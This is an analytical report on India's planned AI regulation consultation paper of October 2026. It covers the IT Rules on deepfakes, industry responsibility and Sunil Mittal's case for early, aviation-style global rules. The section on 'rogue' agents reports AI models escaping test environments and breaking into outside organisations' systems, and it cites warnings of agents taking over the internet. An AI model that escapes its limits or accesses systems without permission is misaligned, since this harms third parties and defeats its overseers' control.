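# How Indian industry reacted to the government's October 2026 plan for an AI consultation paper

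## What the government announced and what became of the plan

India has no law specifically on artificial intelligence. On 8 October 2026 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, said the government would publish a consultation paper on regulating AI within a month, and he told the technology industry to take primary responsibility for the risks. A consultation paper is a non-binding document in which a government sets out possible rules and invites comments from the public and companies. Within a week Sunil Mittal and Sharat Sinha, two leaders of the Airtel telecommunications group, had spoken in favour of safeguards on AI, each for his own reasons. The paper had still not appeared on 6 December 2026, so they and others in Indian business were reacting only to the minister's outline.

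### The announcement

Vaishnaw was speaking in New Delhi at the Indian launch of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, subtitled *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. He said it was time for India to have a regulatory framework for AI. The New Indian Express, in *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026), quoted him as saying that he would "request the department to come out with a regulation-focused consultation paper". The wording suggests that he was ordering the paper that day and that no draft was nearly finished. If so, one month was an ambitious timeline from the start.

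Vaishnaw said safety in the use of AI was the most important point. He also warned that deepfakes were a nuisance that could cause huge problems in society. Deepfakes are AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video that pass for genuine recordings. He said their quality was improving rapidly, and that people who could no longer tell them from real recordings believed them and did wrong things as a result. The paper would also cover harm to users, cybersecurity, psychological disorders, training in new skills, and ensuring that AI leaves no section of society behind.

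The problems on this list call for different remedies. A legislature can ban harmful deepfakes or require companies to label them, but retraining workers depends mostly on public spending and schooling. "Psychological disorders" could mean a teenager's dependence on a chatbot or an adult's delusions that a chatbot has fed, and these would also need different remedies. Companies could learn from the list what worried the minister, but not which businesses would have new duties or what the penalties for a breach would be.

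The consultation paper's purpose was clearer. Aryan (2026), in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, quoted the minister as saying that the paper "will form the basis for the regulations on AI". Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) likewise described it as the foundation of a later framework. Some headlines overstated the plan. The New Indian Express' headline promised the framework itself in a month, but Vaishnaw had promised only a paper to start discussion of one.

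In the same speech, Vaishnaw said the government would draw up a panel of approved firms and startups, which could then bid when departments wanted to buy AI systems. He also described a five-year agreement to secure computing capacity. The government estimated that it needed 10,000 GPUs, the chips on which most AI models run, and its first tender was for 5,000. Some of the companies that will comment on regulation therefore also hope to sell to the government that is drafting it, which may give them a reason to welcome the plan.

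### From a paper to binding rules

The department Vaishnaw meant is the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which administers the Information Technology Act of 2000, India's main law on online services and computer crime. When a consultation closes, officials read the comments, decide what to keep and start drafting. What they draft depends on how much power the government already has.

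If an existing Act lets the government make rules on a subject, the ministry can issue them by official notification, without a new Act of Parliament. MeitY did this in February 2026, when it amended its IT rules to make online platforms remove flagged AI-generated content within three hours. Such rules are fairly quick to make, but they cannot go beyond the Act that authorises them, and the IT Act predates today's AI systems by two decades. A new law can go as far as Parliament wishes, but it takes longer because the ministry has to draft a bill and get it approved by the cabinet, both houses and the president.

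Vaishnaw's one-month promise covered only the first step towards a law. In July 2026, IT Secretary S. Krishnan, MeitY's most senior civil servant, had told reporters that the ministry could prepare draft legislation, but that he could not comment on when it would finally come out (The Pioneer, *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, 2026).

Another Indian consultation on AI gives some idea of how long the later steps can take. On 8 December 2025 the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade, part of the commerce ministry, asked for comments on a working paper about generative AI and copyright. Digital Policy Alert, a database of policy changes, gives 7 January 2026 as the original closing date. The department then extended the deadline by 30 days, to 6 February, according to CADE Project's *India extends consultation deadline on generative AI and copyright policy*.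 The committee behind the paper had said it would publish a second part within two months of the first. On 4 October, four days before Vaishnaw made his own promise, Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported that the committee had not yet prepared it. A different department ran this consultation, so the case is little evidence of how fast MeitY will move, but it shows that an Indian consultation can open on time, collect comments and then stall.

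Vaishnaw also argued that AI cannot be regulated by law alone and that India needs a "techno-legal" solution, the government's term for regulation that combines legal duties with technical measures. For example, MeitY has proposed that AI-generated video carry a clear label for as long as it is on screen. Such a duty works only if software can attach the label and other software can detect a video from which someone has removed it. The government already funds some of the technical work through its IndiaAI Mission, a public programme to build up the country's AI capacity, which supports projects on detecting deepfakes, reducing bias and assessing AI risks.

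In July, Krishnan gave the practical reason for this approach while speaking about virtual private networks, which hide a user's location and traffic. Providers are supposed to register in India, but many do not, and serve Indian customers from abroad. Krishnan concluded that the government had to look at technical and legal solutions together, as Kumar (2026) reported in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*. Any Indian rule on AI models that companies run from other countries would face the same difficulty. The term "techno-legal" is weak because it does not specify the balance between law and technology. It could describe strict statutory duties backed by detection tools, or a short law that leaves nearly everything to engineering standards the industry writes for itself. A company deciding whether to support the plan would care mainly about which of these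 the government intends.

### The policy before October

Less than a year earlier, the government had held that India needed no general AI law. MeitY set out its approach in the India AI Governance Guidelines, a set of non-binding recommendations. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) dates their release to 5 November 2025. Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), an agency report of 8 October 2026, places it "earlier this year", but the 2025 date is right. Business Standard reported in September 2025 that the government would release an AI governance framework in the coming days, and by December 2025 ministers were already describing the framework to Parliament.

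The Guidelines rest on seven principles: trust as the foundation; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; systems that are understandable by design; and safety, resilience and sustainability. Most of these could appear in any country's AI policy, but "innovation over restraint" is distinctive. It means that, other things being equal, responsible innovation should take priority over caution, and it put the government on record as reluctant to slow companies down.

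The recommendations fall into six areas: infrastructure, building skills and capacity, policy and regulation, reducing risk, accountability, and institutions. MeitY named misinformation, deepfakes, biased algorithms and unintended harm to society among the main risks. It proposed an AI Governance Group, a Technology and Policy Expert Committee to support it, and an AI Safety Institute. It also recommended reviewing existing laws for gaps, including those on liability, data protection, copyright, content authentication and the misuse of generative AI.

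On 19 December 2025, according to EconoTimes, the government told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, that the framework was enough because it could rely on existing laws and the regulators of individual industries. The government said the Information Technology Act and the data-protection laws could deal with many of the risks, and that a single law covering all sectors was not needed at that stage.

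That position has a sound argument behind it. Fraud is a crime whether or not the fraudster used a cloned voice, and a banking regulator understands lending better than a new AI authority would. A general law could also fix definitions that soon become outdated as the technology changes. But the argument depends on existing laws covering the harms that matter, and MeitY had just recommended a review to find out where they did not. The words "at that stage" meant that the government had postponed the question of a law without ruling one out.

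In January 2026, the government's annual Economic Survey also recommended separate approaches for separate sectors, as part of a bottom-up AI strategy under a single vision. Its chapter on AI, *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, based this recommendation on India's limited capital, computing power and energy. The chapter is about how India should build and use AI, so it is only indirect evidence of what the government thought about regulation.

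### The turn towards a law

The change of position began in early summer, though it is often dated to October. In June 2026 Vaishnaw told the news agency PTI that the existing information technology law long predated the rapid rise of AI, and that a new legal framework might be necessary. He said that talks with industry were under way and that the government would seek a balance between innovation and regulation.

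Krishnan went a little further on 3 July, on the sidelines of a cybersecurity event held by the Confederation of Indian Industry, one of the country's main business associations. He said that new rules under old laws had been adequate for the first concerns about AI, such as deepfakes, but that now "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". He added that this conversation had begun. Indian companies that follow the ministry therefore had three months' notice before Vaishnaw announced the paper, and some of them had heard it at their own trade body's event.

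Vaishnaw made his firmest statement on 23 October at the broadcaster NDTV's World Summit in New Delhi. Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026) reported him saying that the risks of AI had crossed a "threshold" and that the time had come for a law. He named banking, finance, insurance, manufacturing and services as sectors adopting AI rapidly, but set out no draft obligations for them. He also urged the countries with the three or four strongest AI industries to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology. The Telugu daily Andhrajyothy's *ఏఐ నియంత్రణకు చట్టం?* (2026) added that the government would seek the views of experts, citizens and companies, and that Vaishnaw wanted AI to remain under human control at all times.

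This was consistent with what he had said two weeks before, since the view that law alone cannot regulate AI implies that there will be some law. But his emphasis had changed. On 8 October he spoke of a framework and regulations, which MeitY might have made under the IT Act. A new law requires a bill and a debate in Parliament, which would take longer, but it could impose duties that the current Act cannot support.

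EconoTimes noted that Vaishnaw did not explain what had brought him to this point. Andhrajyothy put his remarks in the context of worldwide concern about AI models that break their limits and act covertly, and of calls for legislation from the heads of AI companies, but Vaishnaw may have had other reasons.

Mittal and Sinha spoke in the week after 8 October, before the minister said outright that India needed an AI law. Anyone who had followed Krishnan in July could have guessed where the ministry was heading, but welcoming safeguards at that point did not amount to endorsing a law.

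### The missed deadline

Over the same months the timetable became vaguer. At the NDTV summit, Vaishnaw said the paper would come "in the coming weeks" but gave no date. He did not repeat his original one-month deadline, although about two weeks of it remained. No paper had appeared by 8 November, when the month ended.

Four weeks later, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models. It added that the delay came amid global concerns over AI and encryption, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret.

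MeitY's explanation has some merit. The outline of 8 October gave deepfakes a prominent place and mentioned cybersecurity as one subject among several. If officials have since concluded that the most capable models threaten encryption, a paper with the October priorities could look dated when it came out, and companies would comment on the wrong questions. Taking a few weeks to redraft the paper would be a reasonable way to avoid that.

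By December the ministry was giving the progress of AI models as the reason for a delay. But advanced models will go on developing, and a ministry that waits for them to settle will not publish at all. A consultation paper is the kind of document best suited to uncertainty, since officials can include a new and poorly understood risk as a question and let people who know the subject reply. The ministry's explanation is also in tension with the minister's own argument in October, when he gave the growth of AI's risks as the reason to act.

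The delay may also have more ordinary causes. MeitY has missed a date of this kind before. In September 2025 it promised a governance framework "in the coming days", then released it on 5 November, at least five weeks later. Given that record, a month's delay is unremarkable and weak evidence that the government has lost interest in the idea. It still leaves companies in an awkward position, because they know that the minister wants a law, but his ministry may now be revising the list of subjects he gave in October.

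The main dates are these:

- 8 October 2026: Vaishnaw promises a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month.
- By 15 October: Sunil Mittal and Sharat Sinha of the Airtel group speak in favour of safeguards.
- 23 October: Vaishnaw says that AI's risks now call for a law and that the paper will come in the coming weeks.
- 8 November: the one-month deadline passes with no paper.
- 6 December: Hindustan Times reports the delay and MeitY's reason for it.

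## The minister's demand that technology companies take primary responsibility

Vaishnaw said on 8 October, "The industry has to take the primary responsibility." According to The New Indian Express, he was speaking of cybersecurity, safety, user harm, psychological disorders and deepfakes. Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month* quoted another sentence from the speech: "The bulk of the responsibility has to be on industry." Both sentences leave some responsibility to others, but Vaishnaw did not say to whom or how much.

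He did not say which companies he meant by industry either. Free Press Journal took him to mean businesses that develop or deploy AI systems, which would cover both a company that trains a model and a bank that uses it to answer customers. The news agency IANS linked the demand to cyberattacks and deepfakes, which also involve other companies, such as social media platforms where deepfakes spread and telecom operators whose networks carry fraudulent calls.

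It is also unclear what these companies would have to do. Taking responsibility could mean preventing harm, compensating victims afterwards, or helping to run the regulatory system. Aryan's report of the speech gives some support to the last reading, since it describes a significant role for industry in implementing the rules. Under that reading, a platform that built a deepfake detector and ran it on every upload would be meeting its responsibility, even if nobody could sue it when the detector failed.

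Vaishnaw named no penalty in October, but he had been blunter with social media companies in a February speech to the Digital News Publishers Association. His principles for them included keeping users safe and obtaining a person's consent before generating content with their face or voice, and he said that "non-adherence to these principles will definitely make them responsible" (Aryan, 2026, *Social media firms must take responsibility for hosted content*). So he probably has legal liability in mind, at least for platforms.

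### The case for the demand

The best argument for putting the main burden on companies is that they are best placed to prevent harm. A developer knows what data it used to train a model, what its tests found and which failures it decided to tolerate. It can fix the model before release, which protects every later user. A pensioner who receives a call in a cloned voice can do none of this, and the police usually get involved after the money has gone. The company also earns the revenue from the product. If others bear the losses, it has too little reason to spend money on preventing harm.

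Vaishnaw's own reasons in the February speech were mostly about platforms. He argued that they had grown from neutral intermediaries into powerful media entities whose algorithms could spread false information to millions of people within hours, according to exchange4media's *Platforms must take responsibility for content being hosted & published* (2026). His point was that a company that chooses what each user sees does more than carry other people's content, which is what an intermediary does in law. The Week's *Trust, consent, accountability* (2026) reported his view that online safety was the platforms' own responsibility and did not rest merely with regulators or users. News On AIR's *I&B Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw says, synthetic content should not be generated* (2026) reported that he also wanted platforms to act against cyber fraud before anyone complained.

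He has held this view since at least November 2024, when he asked who would take responsibility for content that platforms published without verifying it, and questioned whether legal protections from the 1990s still made sense, according to Storyboard18's *Ashwini Vaishnaw calls for rethinking how digital media platforms should be held*. His audience in February stood to gain from this argument, though that doesn't make it wrong. News publishers compete with platforms for readers and advertising, and in the same speech Vaishnaw told platforms to share more revenue with them.

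The argument is strongest for a company that controls the system causing the harm. It is weaker for a small Indian firm that builds a product on a foreign developer's model, because the firm cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model, though it can still choose where and for which tasks to use it. Vaishnaw's reference to "industry" leaves open the separate question of how the law should divide liability between the developer and the firm.

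The government does some of the preventive work itself. In remarks published as *Ashwini Vaishnaw, Union Minister of Electronics and Information Technology*, the minister described how India's AI Safety Institute works with universities on technical ways to prevent harm. In January 2026 he told a global summit that Indian-made tools should produce safeguards that courts would accept as evidence, according to *India adopts 'techno-legal' approach to regulate AI, minister says* (Patel, 2026). This work affects how much responsibility platforms can bear, because they could not reasonably be blamed for failing to use detection tools that did not yet exist.

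### What the law already requires for deepfakes

Indian law already defines much of what responsibility means for deepfakes. MeitY amended its IT rules on 10 February 2026, and the changes took effect on 20 February, giving platforms ten days to prepare. On 26 February, MeitY published *Corrigenda* (2026) to correct two passages that had cited India's code of criminal procedure but mistakenly omitted the penal code.

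The amended rules apply to "synthetically generated information". Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, a summary on a government-backed portal, defines this as audio, visual or audio-visual material created or altered using a computer. The material must also appear real and show a person or event in a way that viewers are likely to take for genuine. This includes a cloned voice but not an obvious cartoon. *Rules to regulate AI generated content notified* (Raghuvanshi, 2026) reports that routine editing, accessibility tools, academic use and good-faith technical corrections are exempt. *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026* (Walia, 2026) notes that written text on its own is also outside the definition.

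A service that lets people make synthetic media must stop them from generating prohibited material, including deceptive depictions of real people, and must label what it permits, as the law firm Nishith Desai Associates' *AI generated content and combating deepfakes* (2026) explains. Audio needs an audible disclosure. Where feasible, the service must also embed permanent metadata in the file about its origin, and nobody may remove the label, according to SCC Online's *IT Rules 2026 AI and intermediary compliance* (2026).

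The largest social media platforms must also ask users, before publishing a post, whether it is synthetic, check the answer with reasonable technical measures, and add a prominent label if it is. The check matters because a fraudster will answer no. But "reasonable" leaves open how good the check has to be, a gap that the law firm Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* also identifies. No detector catches everything, and the standard could mean anything from a cheap commercial filter to the best system available.

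If unlawful material gets through, the time a platform has to act depends on who reports it:

| What the platform receives | Time to act |
|---|---|
| A complaint about nudity, sexual acts, impersonation or morphed images | 2 hours |
| A court order, or a reasoned notice from an authorised government officer | 3 hours |
| Certain other complaints that ask for removal | 36 hours |
| Any other complaint | 7 days |

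Supreme Court Observer's *Tick tock takedown* reports that the takedown limit fell from 36 hours to three, and from 24 hours to two for intimate images shared without consent. The three-hour limit covers any unlawful information, including ordinary written posts, though news reports often describe it as a rule about AI content. DW noted that the authorities can order the removal of content that breaks any Indian law, including laws on national security and public order.

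Companies' main reason to comply is section 79 of the IT Act, which protects an intermediary from liability for what its users post. To keep this protection, known as safe harbour, the intermediary must follow the due-diligence rules and take down unlawful content when a court or the government notifies it. Raghuvanshi notes that a platform risks losing safe harbour if it fails to verify declarations or act quickly. The platform could then no longer use section 79 to defeat a case, but a claimant or prosecutor would still have to show that it had broken another law, such as the law on defamation or fraud.

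### A fake investment video, from upload to removal

Suppose a fraudster makes a video in which the head of a large Indian company appears to promise investors a return of 30 per cent a month. If he uses a commercial online tool, its operator should block the request. But if he runs a freely downloadable model on his own computer, no intermediary is involved at that stage, and the file carries no label or metadata.

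At 9 a.m. on Monday he uploads it to a large platform and declares that it is not synthetic. The platform then checks the video. A good detector may show that a computer made it, but not whether the company head agreed to appear in it, since some executives do use AI versions of themselves. So the platform might publish the video with a label, which would at least warn viewers. If the detector misses it, the video goes out looking like a genuine recording.

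The company's staff notice the video at noon and file an impersonation complaint on the executive's behalf at 12.30 p.m., which gives the platform until 2.30 p.m. to take it down. If they go to the police instead, a senior officer must send the notice. Newsreel Asia's *Govt Limits Who Can Issue Internet Takedown Orders, But Questions Remain* (2025) reported that, under a rule change MeitY announced in October 2025, only police officers ranked deputy inspector general or above and civil servants ranked joint secretary or above can order a removal. If such an officer sends a reasoned notice at 6 p.m., the platform has until 9 p.m. An ordinary viewer who only suspects a scam would probably have to use one of the slower complaint procedures. The platform must also act if it discovers the violation itself, according to Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI generated content, takedown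 timelines reduced* (2026).

After removing the video, the platform can suspend the account, but it must keep the logs for investigators. Where the law requires it, the platform must also disclose the user's identity to the complainant or the authorities. If the platform leaves the video up until Tuesday, it risks losing its safe harbour for that video, and an investor who lost money on Monday night could try to sue.

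Even if the platform meets every deadline, the video stays online for five and a half hours, which by Vaishnaw's account is long enough for an algorithm to show it to millions. The deadline runs from the complaint, so it limits the damage but doesn't prevent the fraud or help people who have already sent money. Copies on other platforms need separate complaints. Prevention depends mostly on the check at upload, which will become harder if deepfakes keep improving as quickly as Vaishnaw said in October.

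### Whether the same approach fits the other harms

Removal works fairly well for deepfakes because there is a file to find, someone can report it, and deleting it stops further harm. The other items on Vaishnaw's list mostly lack these features.

A chatbot might encourage a user's delusion over three months. The conversation would be private, so no outsider would report it, and the user might not think anything was wrong. Each reply might look harmless by itself. Deleting the worst message on day 80 would not reduce the user's dependence. The February definition would not cover written replies, although it might cover a chatbot with a realistic voice.

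Takedown notices would not stop a cyberattack by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions in software. The agent might scan a hospital's network, find a flaw, steal a password and copy the patient records, all within minutes. There would be no post for a platform to take down, and sending a notice three hours later would not get the records back. The developer could help by refusing such requests, watching for suspicious patterns of use and cutting off the attacker's account. But it could do none of this if the attacker had downloaded the model and was running it on his own machines.

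"Safety" and "user harm" are too broad to test in this way. Each could include deepfakes, chatbots, cyberattacks, faulty medical advice or an unfair refusal of a loan.

The threat of losing safe harbour is also hard to apply to chatbot makers. It works on social media companies because, without safe harbour, they would face claims over other people's posts. Safe harbour covers intermediaries, which receive, store or send information on someone else's behalf, and a chatbot that composes its own replies does not obviously fit that description. If its maker has no safe harbour, the government cannot threaten to withdraw it. A new law would need another sanction, such as a fine, an order to withdraw the product or a right for victims to claim damages.

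The preventive half of the February rules is a better model. Supreme Court Observer reported that Krishnan, the IT secretary, described the amendments as a move from "reactive moderation to ex ante governance", meaning control before harm occurs. The duties to block prohibited material and verify uploads are preventive in this sense. The equivalent for a chatbot might be testing before release how it responds to users in distress, and for an agent it might be limiting which systems it can reach without a person's approval. Such duties are harder to write and enforce, though. An inspector can see whether a video carries a label, but would have to judge whether a company tested its chatbot well enough, and India would need a regulator with the staff to do that.

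### The danger to lawful speech

Critics of the February rules argue that short deadlines lead platforms to remove lawful speech. The Federal's *AI three-hour takedown rule* described the change from 36 hours to three as a twelve-fold reduction that could produce systematic over-removal. Three hours leaves little time to find a lawyer who knows the relevant Indian law, especially at night, and a platform in doubt has good reason to delete. It may lose its safe harbour if it wrongly keeps an unlawful video, but it annoys only one user if it wrongly removes a satirical one. The amendments add to this imbalance by stating that a platform does not lose its protection when it removes content in compliance with the rules.

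Who sends the notices also matters. LiveLaw's *How IT Act Powers Are Killing Online Dissent* described posts and accounts critical of the government that platforms had blocked on official orders, without a stated reason or a hearing for the user. One order concerned an account that had portrayed the prime minister in "bad taste". These cases are evidence about how officials use their powers, and a longer deadline alone would not have kept the posts online. But it would give a platform time to question a doubtful order. When the government proposed further amendments later in the spring, Amnesty International (2026) objected that they would encourage platforms to remove too much and leave the executive in control of content without a judge's prior approval.

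The government's reply is based on the harm to users. ThePrint reported that Abhishek Singh, a senior MeitY official who also heads the IndiaAI Mission, defended the amendments on that ground, and that the government said it would not tolerate "irresponsible" use of generative AI. Officials can also point to limits on their own powers. The 2025 amendments restricted takedown orders to senior officers and were meant to make removals transparent, proportionate and accountable, according to Digital India's *Government notifies amendments to Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, 2021* (2025). Krishnan told officials that autumn to write precise notices and cite the legal provisions behind them, according to Storyboard18's *MeitY Secretary stresses prudence in government takedown orders of online content*.

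These safeguards should reduce the number of bad orders, and a platform can assess a precise notice faster than a vague one. But they don't require anyone independent to review an order before it reaches the platform. The courts have sometimes intervened afterwards. In March 2024 the Supreme Court suspended an official fact-checking unit that would have decided which posts about the government were false, according to Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026). But in 2025 the Karnataka High Court rejected a platform's challenge to Sahyog, the government portal for sending takedown notices, and an appeal is pending, according to the exam-preparation site Civilsdaily.

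The reply about harm to users is convincing for fraud and intimate images, where a few hours can ruin someone. But victims of impersonation and intimate deepfakes can already use the two-hour complaint procedure, so these cases do little to justify a three-hour limit on every other kind of government order. The limit is easier to defend for a fake video of an event, such as a riot that never happened, because there may be no impersonated person to complain. It is hardest to defend for political satire, because a court may need weeks to decide whether the post is lawful.

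Similar pressure could affect other AI products if a new law imposed heavy penalties for loosely defined harms. A company that feared liability for psychological disorders might stop its chatbot from discussing depression at all, even with people who would find it useful.

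## Sunil Mittal's case for rules before an accident and across borders

Sunil Mittal, the chairman of Bharti Airtel, called for AI regulation on 14 October, six days after Vaishnaw's announcement. He spoke in New Delhi at the Bloomberg New Economy Forum, a conference of business leaders and policymakers. Mittal said that he did not want to stifle AI or stop its growth, but that the time to decide on rules was now, according to a PTI report in Business Standard, *AI shouldn't be stifled, but unchecked use will be 'foolish'* (2026).

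The words "unchecked use" in that headline do not appear in Mittal's quoted remarks. He called it foolish to "let it flow to a level" and think about regulation only after an accident. Rediff ran the same PTI text under a more accurate headline, *Bharti Airtel Chairman Calls For Urgent AI Regulation Before Accidents Occur* (2026). "Unchecked use" suggests limits on what people do with AI, whereas Mittal was talking about when to regulate, and someone could agree with him on that and still want very light rules.

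Mittal mentioned the consultation paper only in passing, saying that India was putting one out on regulations and guardrails. PTI reported no comment from him on what the paper should contain, or on Vaishnaw's demand that industry take primary responsibility. So the speech is good evidence that he wants some regulation soon, but not that he would accept any particular duty for his own company.

### The argument for acting early

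His argument, with one unstated step filled in, runs like this:

1. People already use AI, and AI agents are spreading.
2. Some agents have behaved unpredictably.
3. Governments have not kept pace.
4. A serious accident could therefore happen before there are rules to prevent it.
5. Making rules beforehand costs less than suffering the accident and making them afterwards.

Mittal asked, "Are we going to wake up only when an accident happens". He took the answer to be obvious and left the last step of his argument unstated.

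Few people dispute that AI agents are spreading. MeitY's explanation for its late paper supports the claim about governments. India has laws that apply to AI, but some are poorly suited to accidents. The hacking offence in the IT Act, for example, requires a dishonest or fraudulent act. If an agent got into another company's computers while doing a task its user thought harmless, a prosecutor would struggle to find anyone who had acted dishonestly or fraudulently.

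Mittal also differs from Vaishnaw in worrying about accidents, whereas most of the deepfakes that trouble the minister are deliberate. Deepfakes have already caused harm, so it is too late to act before any occurs. "Safety" or "cybersecurity" on Vaishnaw's list might cover accidents, but his outline did not single out agents. Mittal therefore welcomed a paper on regulation for a reason the government had barely mentioned when it announced the plan.

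### The reports of "rogue" agents

Mittal referred to agents running "rogue" and to the concerns of prominent technology founders, but PTI's report doesn't name any incident or founder. He had several recent cases to draw on, including disclosures by three American developers listed in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026). In July, OpenAI revealed that its models had left a closed testing environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where programmers keep and exchange code. In August, Meta reported that one of its models had accidentally got online and exploited a weakness in another firm's systems. In September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' computers without permission.

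Three developers reported such behaviour in three months, so one firm's carelessness is unlikely to explain it. The effects also reached outsiders who had not agreed to take part in any test, which makes these cases relevant to a regulator. But Anthropic's incidents happened during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI's began in a testing environment too, so they provide little evidence of how often an agent that handles billing questions for a telecom company would do anything similar. The companies also reported on themselves, so the number of known cases depends on how closely each one looked and how much it chose to publish.

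An agent can cause an accident without turning against its makers, although the word "rogue" may suggest that it did. It could cross a boundary simply because the boundary kept it from completing its task. Mittal's argument applies equally in that case, because the hospital or bank on the other side suffers the same damage.

The most likely candidate among the founders is Dario Amodei, co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic. On 12 September he published an essay urging AI companies to slow how fast they improve their models. He wrote that within six to twelve months agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" and causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported the call, according to Lee. Hindustan Times' *Why does Bill Gates want AI laws?* (2026) reported that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates argued two weeks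 later that self-regulation by AI companies was not enough.

These warnings deserve some weight because developers see their models before anyone else does, and a call to slow down goes against their interest in selling the next one. But Amodei's figure is a forecast about agents that did not exist when he wrote, and large developers might gain from regulation if smaller rivals could not afford to comply.

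### Whether early rules would address the right risk

The hardest step to defend is the unstated one about the downsides of making rules early. Lawmakers who act before an accident have to guess what it will look like. If they guess wrong, companies pay for precautions that prevent nothing, inspectors spend their time in the wrong places, and the public wrongly believes the problem has been dealt with. A bad law can also be slow to repeal, because firms that have paid to comply may not want newcomers to avoid the same expense.

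The European Union's experience shows how easily this can happen. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating, and the final law of 2024 has a whole chapter on such models. If the EU had passed the draft quickly, the law would have had a large gap. India's deepfake rules came after the harm was familiar. This helped MeitY define what it was regulating, but people had already lost money and reputations.

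Some invented figures illustrate what the disagreement depends on. Suppose an AI accident in India next year has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would cost ₹200 billion, and a detailed set of rules would cost companies ₹5 billion. If the rules address the right risk, they halve the chance of the accident, which saves ₹10 billion on average, twice what the rules cost. But if lawmakers have only a one-in-three chance of having picked the right risk, the average saving falls to about ₹3.3 billion, less than the rules cost. The rules break even when that chance is one in two. Acting early is more attractive when the possible accident is larger, and less attractive when the technology is poorly understood.

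Supporters of early action can reply that some rules don't depend on guessing what will fail next. Two days before Mittal spoke, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for global AI regulation that would include an emergency brake for developers, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk*. Smith also wanted the law to require companies to write incident reports. The Jerusalem Post's *AI is less regulated than a carton of milk, Microsoft president warns* quotes him as saying, "We know how to do this for other products." A duty to report is useful whether the next failure involves a bank's agent or a hospital's. It also covers near misses, so officials can learn what is going wrong before anyone suffers a large loss.

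In the same invented example, such a general duty might cost ₹1 billion and reduce the chance of any accident only from 10 per cent to 9. It would still save ₹2 billion on average. Such duties involve some guesswork, since a law must define an "incident", and an emergency brake doesn't help if the model is running on a stranger's computer. But a wrong definition would be easier to correct than a licensing system built around the wrong danger.

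Mittal did not say what kind of rules he wanted. His case for making them before an accident is convincing for rules on reporting, testing and the power to shut a system down. It is much weaker for detailed rules about particular products, where waiting for evidence may lead to a better law.

### The comparison with aviation

Mittal also demanded that AI rules cross borders. He said an AI system had to be part of a global system, and he gave aviation as his model. He said an international framework governs how airport slots are allocated and how flights operate between countries, whatever the aircraft's nationality. He wanted the same approach to AI systems, whether they came from China, the United States or anywhere else.

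He added that Prime Minister Narendra Modi had spoken about aviation the day before. PTI does not report that Modi connected aviation with AI, and Mittal may well have made that connection himself. According to Open Magazine's *Power To Empower* (2026), Modi told the forum that technology should create opportunities for millions and not remain concentrated among a few, and he gave India's digital payments system as an example. Brajabasi (2026), in *Bloomberg forum*, summed up the speech as a call for global collaboration in technology and innovation.

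Others had already compared AI with aviation, but to make different points. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, wrote on 17 September that thousands of standards keep air passengers safe and that nobody would board without them, so AI would eventually need something similar if people were to trust it. Two days earlier, Sam Altman had praised America's aviation regulator and its accident investigators for learning from each failure. "Accidents are going to happen," he said, in The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026). His position is compatible with Mittal's, even though it sounds like the attitude Mittal called foolish, because an investigator can only learn from an accident if a law has already created the investigator's office, required companies to report and made them preserve the evidence.

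Aviation has no single world regulator. Its basic treaty is the Chicago Convention of 1944, which set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a United Nations agency. Much of the work remains with national governments:

| Task | Who does it in aviation | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Set minimum safety standards | ICAO's member states, under the Chicago Convention | No worldwide body with binding standards |
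| Approve an aircraft design | A national or regional authority, whose approval others often accept after their own checks | Mostly the developer's own tests, with some government evaluation |
| Let a foreign airline fly in | Each government, usually by agreement with the other country | Each government's power to restrict a foreign service |
| Allocate slots at a congested airport | A coordinator or the airport operator | None |

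Slots are the weakest part of the comparison. A slot is permission to use a busy airport at a particular time. Local coordinators allocate slots, not under any treaty but usually by following guidelines that associations of airlines, airports and coordinators publish together. Slots exist because two aircraft cannot use one runway at the same moment, and AI models do not compete for anything of that kind.

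Nationality also matters more in aviation than Mittal suggested. Governments bargain over how often each other's airlines may fly, and India has for years limited the seats that Dubai's airlines can offer on Indian routes. His comparison with AI holds for safety, where nationality matters much less. An Indian passenger on a foreign airliner can rely on a foreign authority's checks because countries agreed on minimum standards and accept one another's certificates when those standards are met. An Indian bank that uses an American or Chinese model has no comparable assurance. If governments agreed on what a safety test must cover, the bank could rely on a test done abroad, and the developer would not have to repeat it in every country. Airtel would also have a commercial reason to prefer this, because it operates in India and many African countries.

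Aviation also shows how common standards can work without an international body to enforce them. ICAO cannot ground an airline, but governments can refuse access to their airports. In January 2014 the US Federal Aviation Administration found that India's aviation regulator fell short of ICAO standards, and it barred Indian airlines from adding flights to the United States until April 2015, when India had fixed the problems. India is a large market, so it could in principle put similar pressure on AI developers. Enforcement would be harder than with aircraft, which have to land where officials can inspect them. A model can serve Indian customers from a data centre abroad, which is the problem Krishnan described with virtual private networks, or users can download it.

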